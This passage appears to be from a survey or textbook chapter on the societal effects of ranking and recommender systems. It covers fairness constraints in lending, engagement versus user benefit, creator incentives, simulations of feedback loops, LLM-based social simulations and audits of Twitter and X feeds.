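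Dwork and Ilvento also give a remedy that leaves both classifiers unchanged. The page picks one of the advertisers at random and runs only that advertiser's classifier. With even odds, Ann and Beth both see the job advertisement 25% of the time. But more slots stay empty, since Ann now sees an advertisement 65% of the time instead of 90%. No remedy is needed if the household advertiser bids equally for equally qualified people, because (1 − p)p′ is then the same for both.

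Whether the combined system is fair can also depend on how likely selection is. Suppose two students differ by 0.1 in qualification and both apply to the same two colleges. If each college gives one student a 10% chance of admission and the other a 20% chance, their chances of at least one offer are 19% and 36%. That gap of 17 percentage points exceeds the 10 that the fairness measure allows. If the chances at each college are 50% and 60%, the students' chances of at least one offer are 75% and 84%, a gap of 9 points, and the system is fair. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of separate components cannot safely be used to judge the whole system fair or unfair.

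### Fairness constraints with delayed effects

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, work out when fairness constraints on lending cause the delayed harm that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn of. They model a bank that lends to two groups. In their simulation, a borrower gains 75 points of credit score by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so a loan raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. A bank that simply maximizes profit will therefore make only loans that raise the borrower's expected score.

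Now suppose a regulator requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The protected group is 18% of the population. A fifth of its members have a 95% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 50% chance. In the majority, three-fifths have a 95% chance. Without the rule, the bank lends to everyone with a 95% chance of repaying and nobody else, and the protected group's average score rises by 12.75 points.

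To equalize the rates, the bank can raise lending in the protected group to 60% or cut lending in the majority to 20%. Raising lending in the protected group costs the bank less because the majority is large and profitable. The bank now lends to another 40% of the protected group, borrowers who each have a 50% chance of defaulting. Each of these loans lowers the borrower's expected score by 37.5 points, and the group's average falls by 2.25 points.

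If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank prefers to meet the same constraint by cutting lending to the majority instead. The protected group gets the same loans as before, while two-thirds of the creditworthy borrowers in the majority lose theirs.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equalizing lending rates between groups lowered the black group's average score when the bank lost 4 times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, but not when it lost 10 times as much. Equalizing lending rates only among people who would repay caused no decline in either case, though it can in other settings. The simulation covers one round of lending and assumes that refusing someone a loan does not affect their score. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also finds cases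 where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

These constraints do help when they moderately increase lending to people who are likely to repay but whom the bank was turning away. This is more common if the bank has been underestimating the protected group. Liu and colleagues also suggest the more direct approach of maximizing the group's average improvement, subject to a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) similarly trains classifiers under constraints on their later effects. Both approaches require knowing how decisions change people's lives, which a lender cannot learn by testing its classifier's accuracy.

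### Users who watch more than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that relies on engagement to a party host who refills the bowl after seeing a guest finish the potato chips, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The platform in their model has no interest in profit and tries to make its users happy, but it fails because it takes their behaviour as evidence of their preferences.

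The user in the model watches one video after another and has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video, the impulsive side is hooked with probability p, and the user then watches the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. Its interest in the session survives each video with probability q, and once it has lost interest it gets no more value from watching. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span". A video is worth v to the reflective side while the interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The expected number of videos in a session, T, and the expected net benefit to the user, S, are

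T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term comes from videos the user wants to watch, and the second from videos the user watches after their reflective side wants to stop. If S would be negative, the user stays away from the platform, and both are zero.

Let v = 6 and W = 1, and suppose the platform can change its feed in one of two ways.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length (T) | Net benefit (S) |
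|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 49 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 3 videos to 11, but one multiplies the user's benefit by more than five and the other nearly eliminates it. Recording the length of every session instead of the average would not distinguish them. Session length is the sum of two random waiting times (minus one), which depend on q and p in the same way, so swapping the two values leaves the whole distribution unchanged. The two changes would therefore look equally good in an A/B test on session length.

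If the platform kept making the third feed more moreish, sessions would lengthen until p passed 10/11 (about 0.91), at which point S would become negative and the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can vary, the value that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero benefit. They suggest this may be why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

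The platform can tell the two cases apart with other kinds of data. If users have slightly better things to do, so that W is 1.2, the second feed is worth 46.8 to them and the third −1.2. The third feed would therefore drive them away, and the platform could notice this by counting how many people come back. It could also ask users how many videos they had meant to watch, or suggest a break and see whether they leave at once. It would still have to interpret this evidence, because a fall in regretted viewing, for example, may only mean that the users with the most to regret have left.

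Engagement is a good guide to benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p is never above 0.1 and every video is worth 6, a theorem in the paper implies that the user loses at most 0.1 × 6/0.9, or about 0.67 per session, when the platform maximizes engagement. That is a ninth of the value of one video. Both conditions matter. Even with no impulsive viewing, a platform that maximizes engagement might prefer a long series of instructional videos to a short one that answers the user's question. Moreishness is not always bad, since gripping videos may also be more enjoyable on reflection.

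The model is purely theoretical and describes how a user's viewing affects that user. It is relevant to well-being across a population, but it does not cover whether the videos affect anyone else.

### What a ranking rule leads creators to make

The models so far take the supply of content as given. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), creators choose what to make, and the ranker makes no errors. One list of numbers describes each user's tastes, and another describes each item's attributes. An item's value to a user is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of the products of matching numbers), and the ranker shows each user the item with the highest value to them. A creator earns one unit for each user who sees their item and pays a production cost of ‖x‖^β, where ‖x‖ is the size of the attribute list x and β, which is at least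 1, determines how steeply costs rise with quality. Jagadeesan and colleagues look for equilibria, in which no creator could gain by changing strategy alone.

Suppose one user cares only about comedy and the other only about politics. Suppose also that an item's size is the square root of the sum of its squared attributes, and that its cost is its size raised to the power β. An item worth 1 to one user and nothing to the other has attributes (1, 0) or (0, 1) and costs 1, so two specialized items cost 2. An item worth 1 to both users has attributes (1, 1) and costs (√2)^β, which is 1.41 when β = 1, 2 when β = 2, and 4 when β = 4. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that with two creators, equilibria in which everyone makes the same genre exist exactly when β is at most 2. When β is higher, creators spread out over infinitely many blends of comedy and politics, and can make a profit because they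 compete less directly. Content can therefore be uniform or varied under the same perfect ranker, depending on production costs.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth et al., 2022) removes production costs and varies the ranking rule instead. Its ranker shows a user an item with score s with probability proportional to e^(s/τ). When the temperature τ is low, the best match gets almost all the exposure. A high τ also gives weaker matches a substantial share, so the platform can learn about items it would otherwise seldom show (exploration).

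Suppose half the users want comedy and half want politics, and four creators all make an even blend that scores 0.71 with everyone. Each gets 25% of the exposure. If one switched to pure politics, her content would score 1 with half the users and 0 with the others. Her share would rise to 43% at temperature τ = 0.1 but fall to 22.5% at τ = 1. Hron and colleagues likewise find that low exploration leads to specialized content and high exploration to broadly appealing content. The model that predicts users' tastes is equally accurate at both temperatures, so testing it would not reveal whether creators will make specialized or broadly appealing content.

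This is also hard to detect with an A/B test, because the platform cannot easily assign creators to separate versions of the ranker and creators take time to adapt. Hron and colleagues propose calculating the equilibrium before release, and demonstrate this on two public datasets of film ratings and music listening. The calculation's accuracy depends on its model of creators, which assumes that they are rational, know everything relevant and fully control how the system represents their work. Hron and colleagues concede that full control is perhaps the least realistic assumption. Real creators do seem to respond to ranking, judging by reports of what publishers and political parties posted after Facebook changed its feed in 2018.

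Specialization may be harmless, and users with unusual tastes may welcome it. The harm is clearer in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), where creators can spend effort on quality, which users like, or on clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, but clickbait takes less effort. Users consume an item only if it is at least as good as their alternative.

Suppose an item's benefit to the user is 1 + quality − clickbait, its engagement score is quality + clickbait, and clickbait takes almost no effort to add. If the platform ranks by engagement, a creator competing for the top place will add clickbait until the user is about to leave, at which point the benefit is zero. Higher quality only lets the creator add more clickbait before the user leaves. If the platform recommended items at random, neither quality nor clickbait would win a creator more exposure,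 so creators would add neither and the user would get a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendation.

Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, even though it picks the most engaging items from any fixed collection. Making clickbait harder to produce can also lower the average quality of what users consume, because creators tend to produce clickbait and quality together. Immorlica and colleagues found this positive correlation between quality and clickbait in Twitter data.

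The problem disappears if the ranker rewards only quality, since creators then gain nothing from clickbait. Competition between them benefits users, and a better ranker should lead to better content. Immorlica and colleagues describe this benchmark as idealized, because platforms cannot always identify quality from the data they have. Creators' incentives also depend on how a platform treats newcomers. In *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), a new creator earns a share of the revenue from engagement, so the return on better work depends on how much extra exposure the platform gives items that do well early.

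### Creators with generative AI

Generative AI makes some kinds of content almost free to produce. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) studies a platform that cannot tell AI content from human work. Each creator can make one item by hand, at a cost and in their own genre, or take a free one from an AI model, with its genre drawn at random from a fixed distribution. An item earns more if its genre is scarce relative to demand.

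Suppose consumers and creators are evenly split between comedy and local history, and the AI model produces 80% comedy. An item earns its creator 0.5 × √(genre's share of consumers ÷ genre's share of content), and making one by hand costs 0.4. Without AI, supply matches demand, and each creator earns 0.5 and keeps 0.1. If everyone uses AI, a comedy item earns 0.40 and a history item 0.79, for an average of 0.47 at no cost. A creator who went back to making history items by hand would keep only 0.39, so nobody does. Creators are much better off, but local history has fallen from half of the supply to a fifth, and consumers like about 5% fewer items, even though the platform has always shown them content in their own genre.

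The distortion disappears only if the AI model's mix of genres matches consumers' tastes exactly. Otherwise the platform can pay a bonus for scarce content. With a bonus of 0.11 for each history item, a historian would keep 0.50 by working by hand and slightly less on average by using AI, which produces history only a fifth of the time. The bonus attracts human historians even though AI-made history earns it too, so the platform needs no AI detector. Chaimanowong shows that a suitable scheme can raise both the platform's profit and engagement. His model leaves out differences in quality between human and AI work.

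A surge in uploads may also leave the ranker unable to identify good videos. Many platforms test new videos on small audiences and promote those that do well. *After One-Click Video* (2026) argues that this will fail because the supply of attention is fixed. If creators upload five times as many videos, each gets a fifth of the trial views, and the random error in its measured appeal grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. In the paper's demonstration, the platform can no longer pick out good content once AI increases production more than three- to fivefold. The demonstration uses illustrative rules for the loss of users and revenue, so this threshold is not an estimate for any real platform. The paper proposes using a source of information about quality that does not use up viewers' attention.

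Other models have less uniform results. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) cites research that identifies conditions for both symbiosis and conflict between human creators and an AI competitor. In *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026), consumers can read an AI's synthesis instead of going to a content producer, and the equilibrium takes one of three forms depending on how reliable the AI is. In one, no consumer chooses the AI, and producers make the same content as they would if it didn't exist.

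## Simulations of feedback loops

A theorist can work out the simplest feedback loop on paper, just as they can a model with two advertisers or one bank. A platform that keeps retraining its ranker on thousands of users' clicks is too complicated to solve by hand, so researchers simulate it. They write rules for how simulated users choose, let a recommender serve those users for many rounds, retrain it on the results and record what happens to the population.

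### Two equally good songs

A site offers two songs that listeners like equally, and each song starts with one click. The site shows each visitor one song, chosen with probability proportional to its past clicks, and every visitor clicks on the song they see. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.

The first visitor sees each song with probability 1/2. If the first visitor sees song A, the second sees A with probability 2/3. After two visitors, A has gained both clicks with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, neither click with probability 1/3, and one click with probability 1/3. After n visitors, every sequence in which A gains k clicks has the same probability, k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. The probability that A gains k clicks is therefore 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. After 100 visitors, A is as likely to have gained 3 clicks as 50 or 97.

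Each click changes the shares less than the one before, so A's share settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 1. In half of all runs, one song ends up with more than three-quarters of the clicks. The site counts every click correctly in every run, and its count is also a perfectly calibrated forecast, since a song with 80% of past clicks has an 80% chance of getting the next one.

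Small changes to the rules give different results. If each song starts with ten clicks, A's final share is between about 29% and 71% in 95% of runs. If the site shows songs in proportion to the square of their clicks, one song eventually gets all the new clicks. If it uses the square root, the shares always return to half and half. If visitors are slightly more likely to click on one song when they see it, that song eventually takes almost everything, though chance can affect the shares for a very long time before that.

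### Repeated retraining makes users more alike

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, an early and influential simulation study, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) examined how retraining a recommender affects the choices of users with fixed tastes. They simulated 100 users over 100 rounds, in ten separate worlds. Ten new items appear in each round, and each user chooses one item they have not had before. Users know nearly all of an item's value to them in advance, but they discount items lower down the list. A user prefers the tenth item to the first only if it is more than 6.3 times as valuable.

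Chaney and colleagues tested four standard recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one by their content and one by the choices of a user's friends. The fourth used matrix factorization, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from past choices. For comparison, they added a random ranking and an ideal one based on each item's true value to each user.

Chaney and colleagues measured the similarity of two users by the Jaccard index, the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. Two users with 50 items each, 10 of them in common, have an index of 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so they subtracted the similarity that the ideal ranking produced.

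Training each recommender only once, halfway through the simulation, briefly made users slightly more alike than the ideal ranking did. With retraining in every round after the tenth, all four standard recommenders made users more alike than the ideal ranking did. This excess similarity grew with further retraining, but users got no more value from their choices. Users who got the least value tended to be the most homogenized.

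Users' tastes never change in this simulation, so the feedback loop must be what makes their choices more alike. Users choose items partly because they are high on the list, and the next recommender is trained on those choices as evidence of taste. The retraining theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which such a loop settles, but it could settle where users' choices are more alike than their tastes. Algorithms that have similar effects on one measure of the population can also differ on another. Matrix factorization and content-based ranking homogenized users about equally, but matrix factorization concentrated consumption on fewer items.

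### Offline accuracy and simulated deployment

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, most with 1,000 users and 1,700 items. In the main environments, each item belonged to a topic and users rated items from 1 to 5. Each recommender started with 100,000 ratings of randomly chosen items, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate its offline scores. It then served 200 users a round, retraining each time, until it had 200,000 ratings.

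In all six environments, recommenders with better offline scores tended to get higher ratings after deployment, but beyond a certain point, greater accuracy improved ratings very little. Offline scores can also predict commercial results on a real site. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports that recall multiplied by a newly defined metric was a strong proxy for units sold at the online shop OTTO.

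Ratings and sales are system-level results, and the most revealing case for populations is an exception that Krauth and colleagues found when they let tastes change. In this simulation, each recommendation slightly raises a user's liking for its topic and lowers their liking for other topics, and users get bored if they see too much of one topic. A recommender that showed everyone the items with the highest average ratings had almost the same offline nDCG as random recommendations, yet it did much better once deployed in the simulation. It had changed its users' tastes, raising their average liking for two of the topics from about 3 to above 4.5.

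When Krauth and colleagues held users' tastes fixed, the same recommender did no better than random. Both versions of the simulation started with the same tastes and offline data, so no offline score could have predicted the difference in results.

### Does a perfect recommender narrow its users' interests?

Two simulations from 2019 had opposite results on this question. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) modelled one user and 100 items over 5,000 rounds. The user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ is 0 and 73% when μ is 1. A click changes μ by a fixed amount that depends on the item, and seeing the item without clicking changes μ by the same amount in the opposite direction.

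Suppose the step is 0.01, the largest in the simulation, and μ starts at 1. Each time the user sees the item, the expected change in μ is at first 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or 0.0046. As μ rises, clicks become more likely and interest grows faster. After the user has seen the item about 280 times, the chance of a click is about 95%. If μ starts at −1, it falls in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues compared recommenders by how quickly they moved a user's interests from their starting point. An "oracle" that always showed the five items with the highest current interest moved them faster than two learning algorithms that sometimes showed items they had little data on. Random recommendation moved them slowest. A second oracle, which showed the items for which the user's interest moved in the largest steps, was the fastest and also maximized clicks in the long run. Every recommender except the random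 one soon narrowed its recommendations to five items. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates users who each try 20 of 200 items, arranged in a circle with similar items close together. Users don't know how much they will like an item until they try it, but they learn something about similar items each time. Their consumption narrowed most when they chose for themselves and least when an oracle told them how much they would like each item.

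They illustrate the mechanism with four items arranged in a circle. A user who initially expects each item to be worth 0 tries one and finds it is worth 0.5. If half of that value carries over from each item to the next, she now expects 0.25 from the two neighbouring items and 0.125 from the one opposite, so she tries a neighbour. If the first item is worth −0.5 instead, the opposite item has the highest expected value of the remaining three. But she is less certain about it, and if she is risk-averse enough, she will still choose a neighbour. An oracle removes the uncertainty, so she can go straight to a good item on the far side of the circle.

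The two studies measure narrowing differently, but they disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about taste. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a click changes what the user likes, so a perfect recommender keeps strengthening whatever interest is already strong. Aridor and colleagues instead assume that tastes are fixed and that experience only changes what users know about them, so a perfect recommender fills the gaps in that knowledge.

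Researchers can't tell from a click log which assumption is right. Someone who plays more jazz after hearing some may have developed a taste for it, or may have discovered that she already had one. Aridor and colleagues recommend collecting data on what users expect from items, which would help distinguish the two. If clicks change tastes, a platform that wants to avoid narrowing should mix in random and new items, but if users are merely uninformed, it should recommend the items it predicts they will like most.

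### More variety for each shopper, less for the market

In the model of Aridor and colleagues, recommendation broadened each user's consumption but also made users more like one another. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in a simulation based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories.

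After six months of real data, the simulation generates two years of purchases. On each simulated day, the same people shop as in the data and buy the same number of items, but the simulation determines which items they buy. With a probability called the adoption rate, a shopper picks from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise the shopper chooses independently, by a rule that favours popular categories and allows for some exploration. Barlacchi and colleagues tested seven recommenders at adoption rates from 0 to 100%, retraining them every month.

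The measure of diversity was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on a few items. At full adoption, individuals' own purchases were more evenly spread than with no recommendations. Their average coefficient was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the recommender. But most recommenders concentrated purchases across the whole market, reducing collective diversity by as much as 28%.

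Purchases can become more evenly spread for each shopper while becoming more concentrated across the market. Suppose ten shoppers each make ten purchases, nine from a favourite category, different for each shopper, and one of vitamins. The Gini coefficient is 0.4 for each shopper and 0.01 for the market. If recommendations lead everyone to buy five of each instead, the coefficient falls to 0 for each shopper and rises to 0.41 for the market. The individual coefficient falls even though nobody has tried a new category, because it covers only categories the person has bought from. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that much of the apparent gain in individual diversity in their simulation likewise came from repeated purchases of popular items.

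The recommender with the highest accuracy, a neural network called NeuMF, was the exception. At full adoption, it left collective diversity about where it would have been without recommendations, and it made shoppers 33% less similar. This might suggest that better predictions protect diversity, but the other recommenders do not fit that pattern:

| Recommender | Offline accuracy (nDCG) | Similarity between shoppers at full adoption |
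|---|---|---|
| NeuMF | 0.28 | Down 33% |
| LightGCN | 0.20 | Up 110% |
| MultiVAE | 0.17 | Up sharply |
| Item-KNN | 0.15 | Down slightly |

Item-KNN was the least accurate of the personalized recommenders, yet it too made shoppers less alike. Two recommenders with intermediate accuracy made them most alike.

Barlacchi and colleagues note that an earlier field experiment on a retail site also found greater individual diversity but less collective diversity. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on the rule assumed for independent choices. That rule leaves out prices and brand loyalty.

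### Language models as users

Researchers now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to simulate social network users who can read and write posts, unlike the simulated users described so far. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulates 500 users with backgrounds taken from an American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, decides whether one user will post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

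The network came to resemble familiar descriptions of social media. About 92% of follows stayed within a user's own political camp, and the top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts (a correlation of 0.11). Larooij and Törnberg then tried six common remedies, in more extreme forms than a company would probably adopt.

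| Version of the platform | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 203 | |
| Newest posts instead of popular ones | 56 | Partisan users gained influence |
| Less weight for popular posts | 132 | No change in political clustering |
| More posts from the other side | 188 | Little change |
| More posts that show empathy or reasoning | 168 | Partisan users lost influence, and follows within the same camp fell to 87% |
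| No follower or repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting |
| No user biographies | 192 | Little change |

No remedy solved all three problems, and some made one worse. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems can arise without any recommendation algorithm. But half of each timeline on the basic platform consisted of heavily reposted posts by strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The version that showed the newest posts instead is therefore a better test of their claim. Political clustering did not decrease in that version, so ranking was not needed to produce it. The Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so ranking had caused much of the inequality.

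Simulated users may not react to changes in a feed as people do. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compared one of their results with an experiment on people. They showed 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real tweets in each of 20 rounds, some with reliable news added. Adding two news posts raised the share of news in the feed by 4.9 percentage points and its share of engagement by 6.6 points, a ratio of 1.33. In the YouTube experiment on people, news gained 12.0 points in recommendations and 16.3 points in viewing, a ratio of 1.36. The two ratios are close, but the platforms and the behaviour measured were different, and adding four posts in the simulation gave a lower ratio of 1.11.

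Moving the two news posts to the top of the feed had the largest effect in the simulation, producing seven times as much engagement with news as placing them at random, but this effect had no such check. Even in unmodified feeds, the first three of the 40 posts received 70% of engagement. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it. The model receives the whole feed as one long text, and language models are known to treat the parts of a long text unequally. Li and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the size of this effect.

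A more general criticism is that results can depend on details that should not matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Rewriting the players' descriptions from a paragraph into a list, without changing the meaning, reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points when GPT-5.2 played them. The format made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other models and found the same broad patterns, which is some protection against this problem.

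Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 users with fixed opinions. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five significantly increased interaction between like-minded users, but changing how much users remembered made no significant difference. Researchers would have trouble guessing in advance which choices matter.

Simulated people may also be too similar to one another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews that found simulated people drift toward an "average persona". This is a serious weakness in research on polarization, where the people far from the average matter most. Larooij and Törnberg's own review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), concludes that researchers have not done enough to validate such simulations, and that language models may make validation harder because nobody can inspect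 the rules the simulated users follow.

### From a possible mechanism to a real platform

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible. If simulated users with fixed tastes become too similar under repeated retraining, then homogenization does not require changing tastes. A simulation can also isolate a cause, which no platform can do. Krauth and colleagues used one to isolate changes in taste. They regard failure in a simple simulation as strong evidence against a recommender, but do not treat success as evidence that it will work on real users.

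The size of an effect on a real platform depends on quantities that someone has to measure there. Suppose one of the two equally good songs has 80% of the first ten clicks, and some visitors ignore the site's choice and pick a song by tossing a coin. If everyone follows the site, the song's expected share after a million clicks is still 80%. If nine in ten visitors follow it, the expected share is about 60%, and if half do, it is 50.1%. The feedback loop exists in all three cases, but in the last it has almost no lasting effect.

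Matching a simulation to known facts only partly solves this problem, because models with different mechanisms can reproduce the same facts. Jiang et al. and Aridor et al., for example, both present their models as explanations of why film viewers' choices narrow over time. Li et al. propose a harder test, in which researchers use a simulation to predict an experiment's results before running it on people.

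## Audits of what deployed feeds show and reward

Only measurements on a real platform can show what its feed contains. In an audit, researchers record what a live feed shows a person and compare it with a baseline, such as the newest posts from the accounts that person follows. Both sets of posts come from the same user at about the same time, so differences between users cannot explain why the sets differ. Researchers can run an audit without the company's help if enough users agree to install a browser extension.

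### Engagement ranking against the newest tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They collected 1,730 responses from 806 American users, many of whom took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's view of Twitter's engagement-ranked feed, while hiding the page so that the user could not read ahead. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed.

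Users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They judged whether each tweet was political, how angry its author was, and whether the author was hostile to the other political side. They also reported how the tweet made them feel about the left and the right, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

| | Newest tweets | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of all tweets** | | |
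| Author is angry | 18% | 26% |
| Author is hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| **Share of political tweets** | | |
| Author is angry | 52% | 62% |
| Author is hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |
| Reader feels worse about their opponents | 34% | 38% |
| Reader does not want such tweets | 16% | 22% |

The ranking increased hostile tweets by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), measured across users in the newest-tweets feed. Milli and colleagues cite another audit's estimate that people view about 30 tweets in a session. At that rate, the ranking adds roughly one hostile tweet per session. It increased the anger expressed in tweets by more, 0.47 SD. Readers felt more anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked tweets, but also more happiness (0.12 SD), which may help explain why they come back.

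The ranking doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets shown to left-leaning users, from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning tweets stayed at 21%. An audit that measured only political variety would therefore have rated the ranking as harmless or even beneficial.

The ranking worked by its own standard, since Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with it than with a chronological feed. Users in the audit also slightly preferred its tweets overall (by 0.06 SD), although they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets (by 0.18 SD).

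The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% compared with 43%). Their judgments of other people's anger and hostility could also be biased, so the researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the tweets as well, and its labels produced the same pattern.

### A better target with its own side effect

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by stated preference. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. The feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed.

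The stated-preference feed reduced hostility unevenly. It showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side than the engagement feed did, but about as many on the other side, so a larger share of the remaining attacks targeted the other side. It also showed fewer tweets from the other side. In an earlier version of the article, Milli and colleagues warned that such a ranking might reinforce echo chambers. They also found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

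The results depended heavily on how Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets. Each user rated about 18 tweets and wanted to see nearly two-thirds of them, so a typical user approved of about eleven tweets for ten places. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. Tied tweets have the same score, so a test of how well a feed matches users' stated preferences would give the same score to the feeds with and without this tie-break, even though one contains much more hostility.

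This analysis was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets. Engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find some civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. The side effect may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced users' exposure to their own racial or religious group.

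Stated preferences may still be a better guide to what benefits the individual. In the experiment reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was better spent with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted, and were more willing to pay for a service that provided them.

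### Nineteen personal values

A person can want to see a post without sharing the values it expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in X feeds with those users say they hold in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, shortly before a presidential election, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 values from a standard psychological theory, including caring, tradition and obedience to rules. A language model trained on human judgments scored how strongly each post expressed each value.

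Epstein and colleagues used an extension to record each user's "Following" feed, which contains posts from the accounts they follow, and their ranked "For You" feed. They then estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. The likelihood rose most for posts about following rules, a secure society and tradition, and fell for posts that expressed caring or dependability.

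To compare these results with a user's own values, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. For n values without ties, where d is the difference between a value's positions in the two lists,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

The same amplification can suit one user and not another. Suppose a feed amplifies four values in the order rules, tradition, nature, caring. If a user ranks them caring, tradition, nature, rules, the differences in rank are 3, 0, 0 and 3, so Spearman's ρ between the two orders is 1 − 6 × 18/60, or −0.8. For a user who ranks them rules, caring, tradition, nature, ρ is 0.4.

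Posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' own values, with no difference between the parties. Amplification had an average correlation of −0.15 with those values. This is weak, but the expected correlation for a ranker that does not take users' values into account is about zero.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
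| What X amplified, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| What users thought X amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Users from both parties overestimated how well the feed suited their values. In the preregistered second study, the feed again mismatched Democrats' values but slightly matched Republicans'. The safer conclusion is therefore that X's feed fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', not that it fitted nobody's.

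The measure of amplification covers only posts from followed accounts, although the ranked feed also contains posts by strangers. It also cannot show that X's ranker responds to the values themselves. Posts about tradition might be amplified because their authors are popular or because they concern topics in the news.

### The loop through replies

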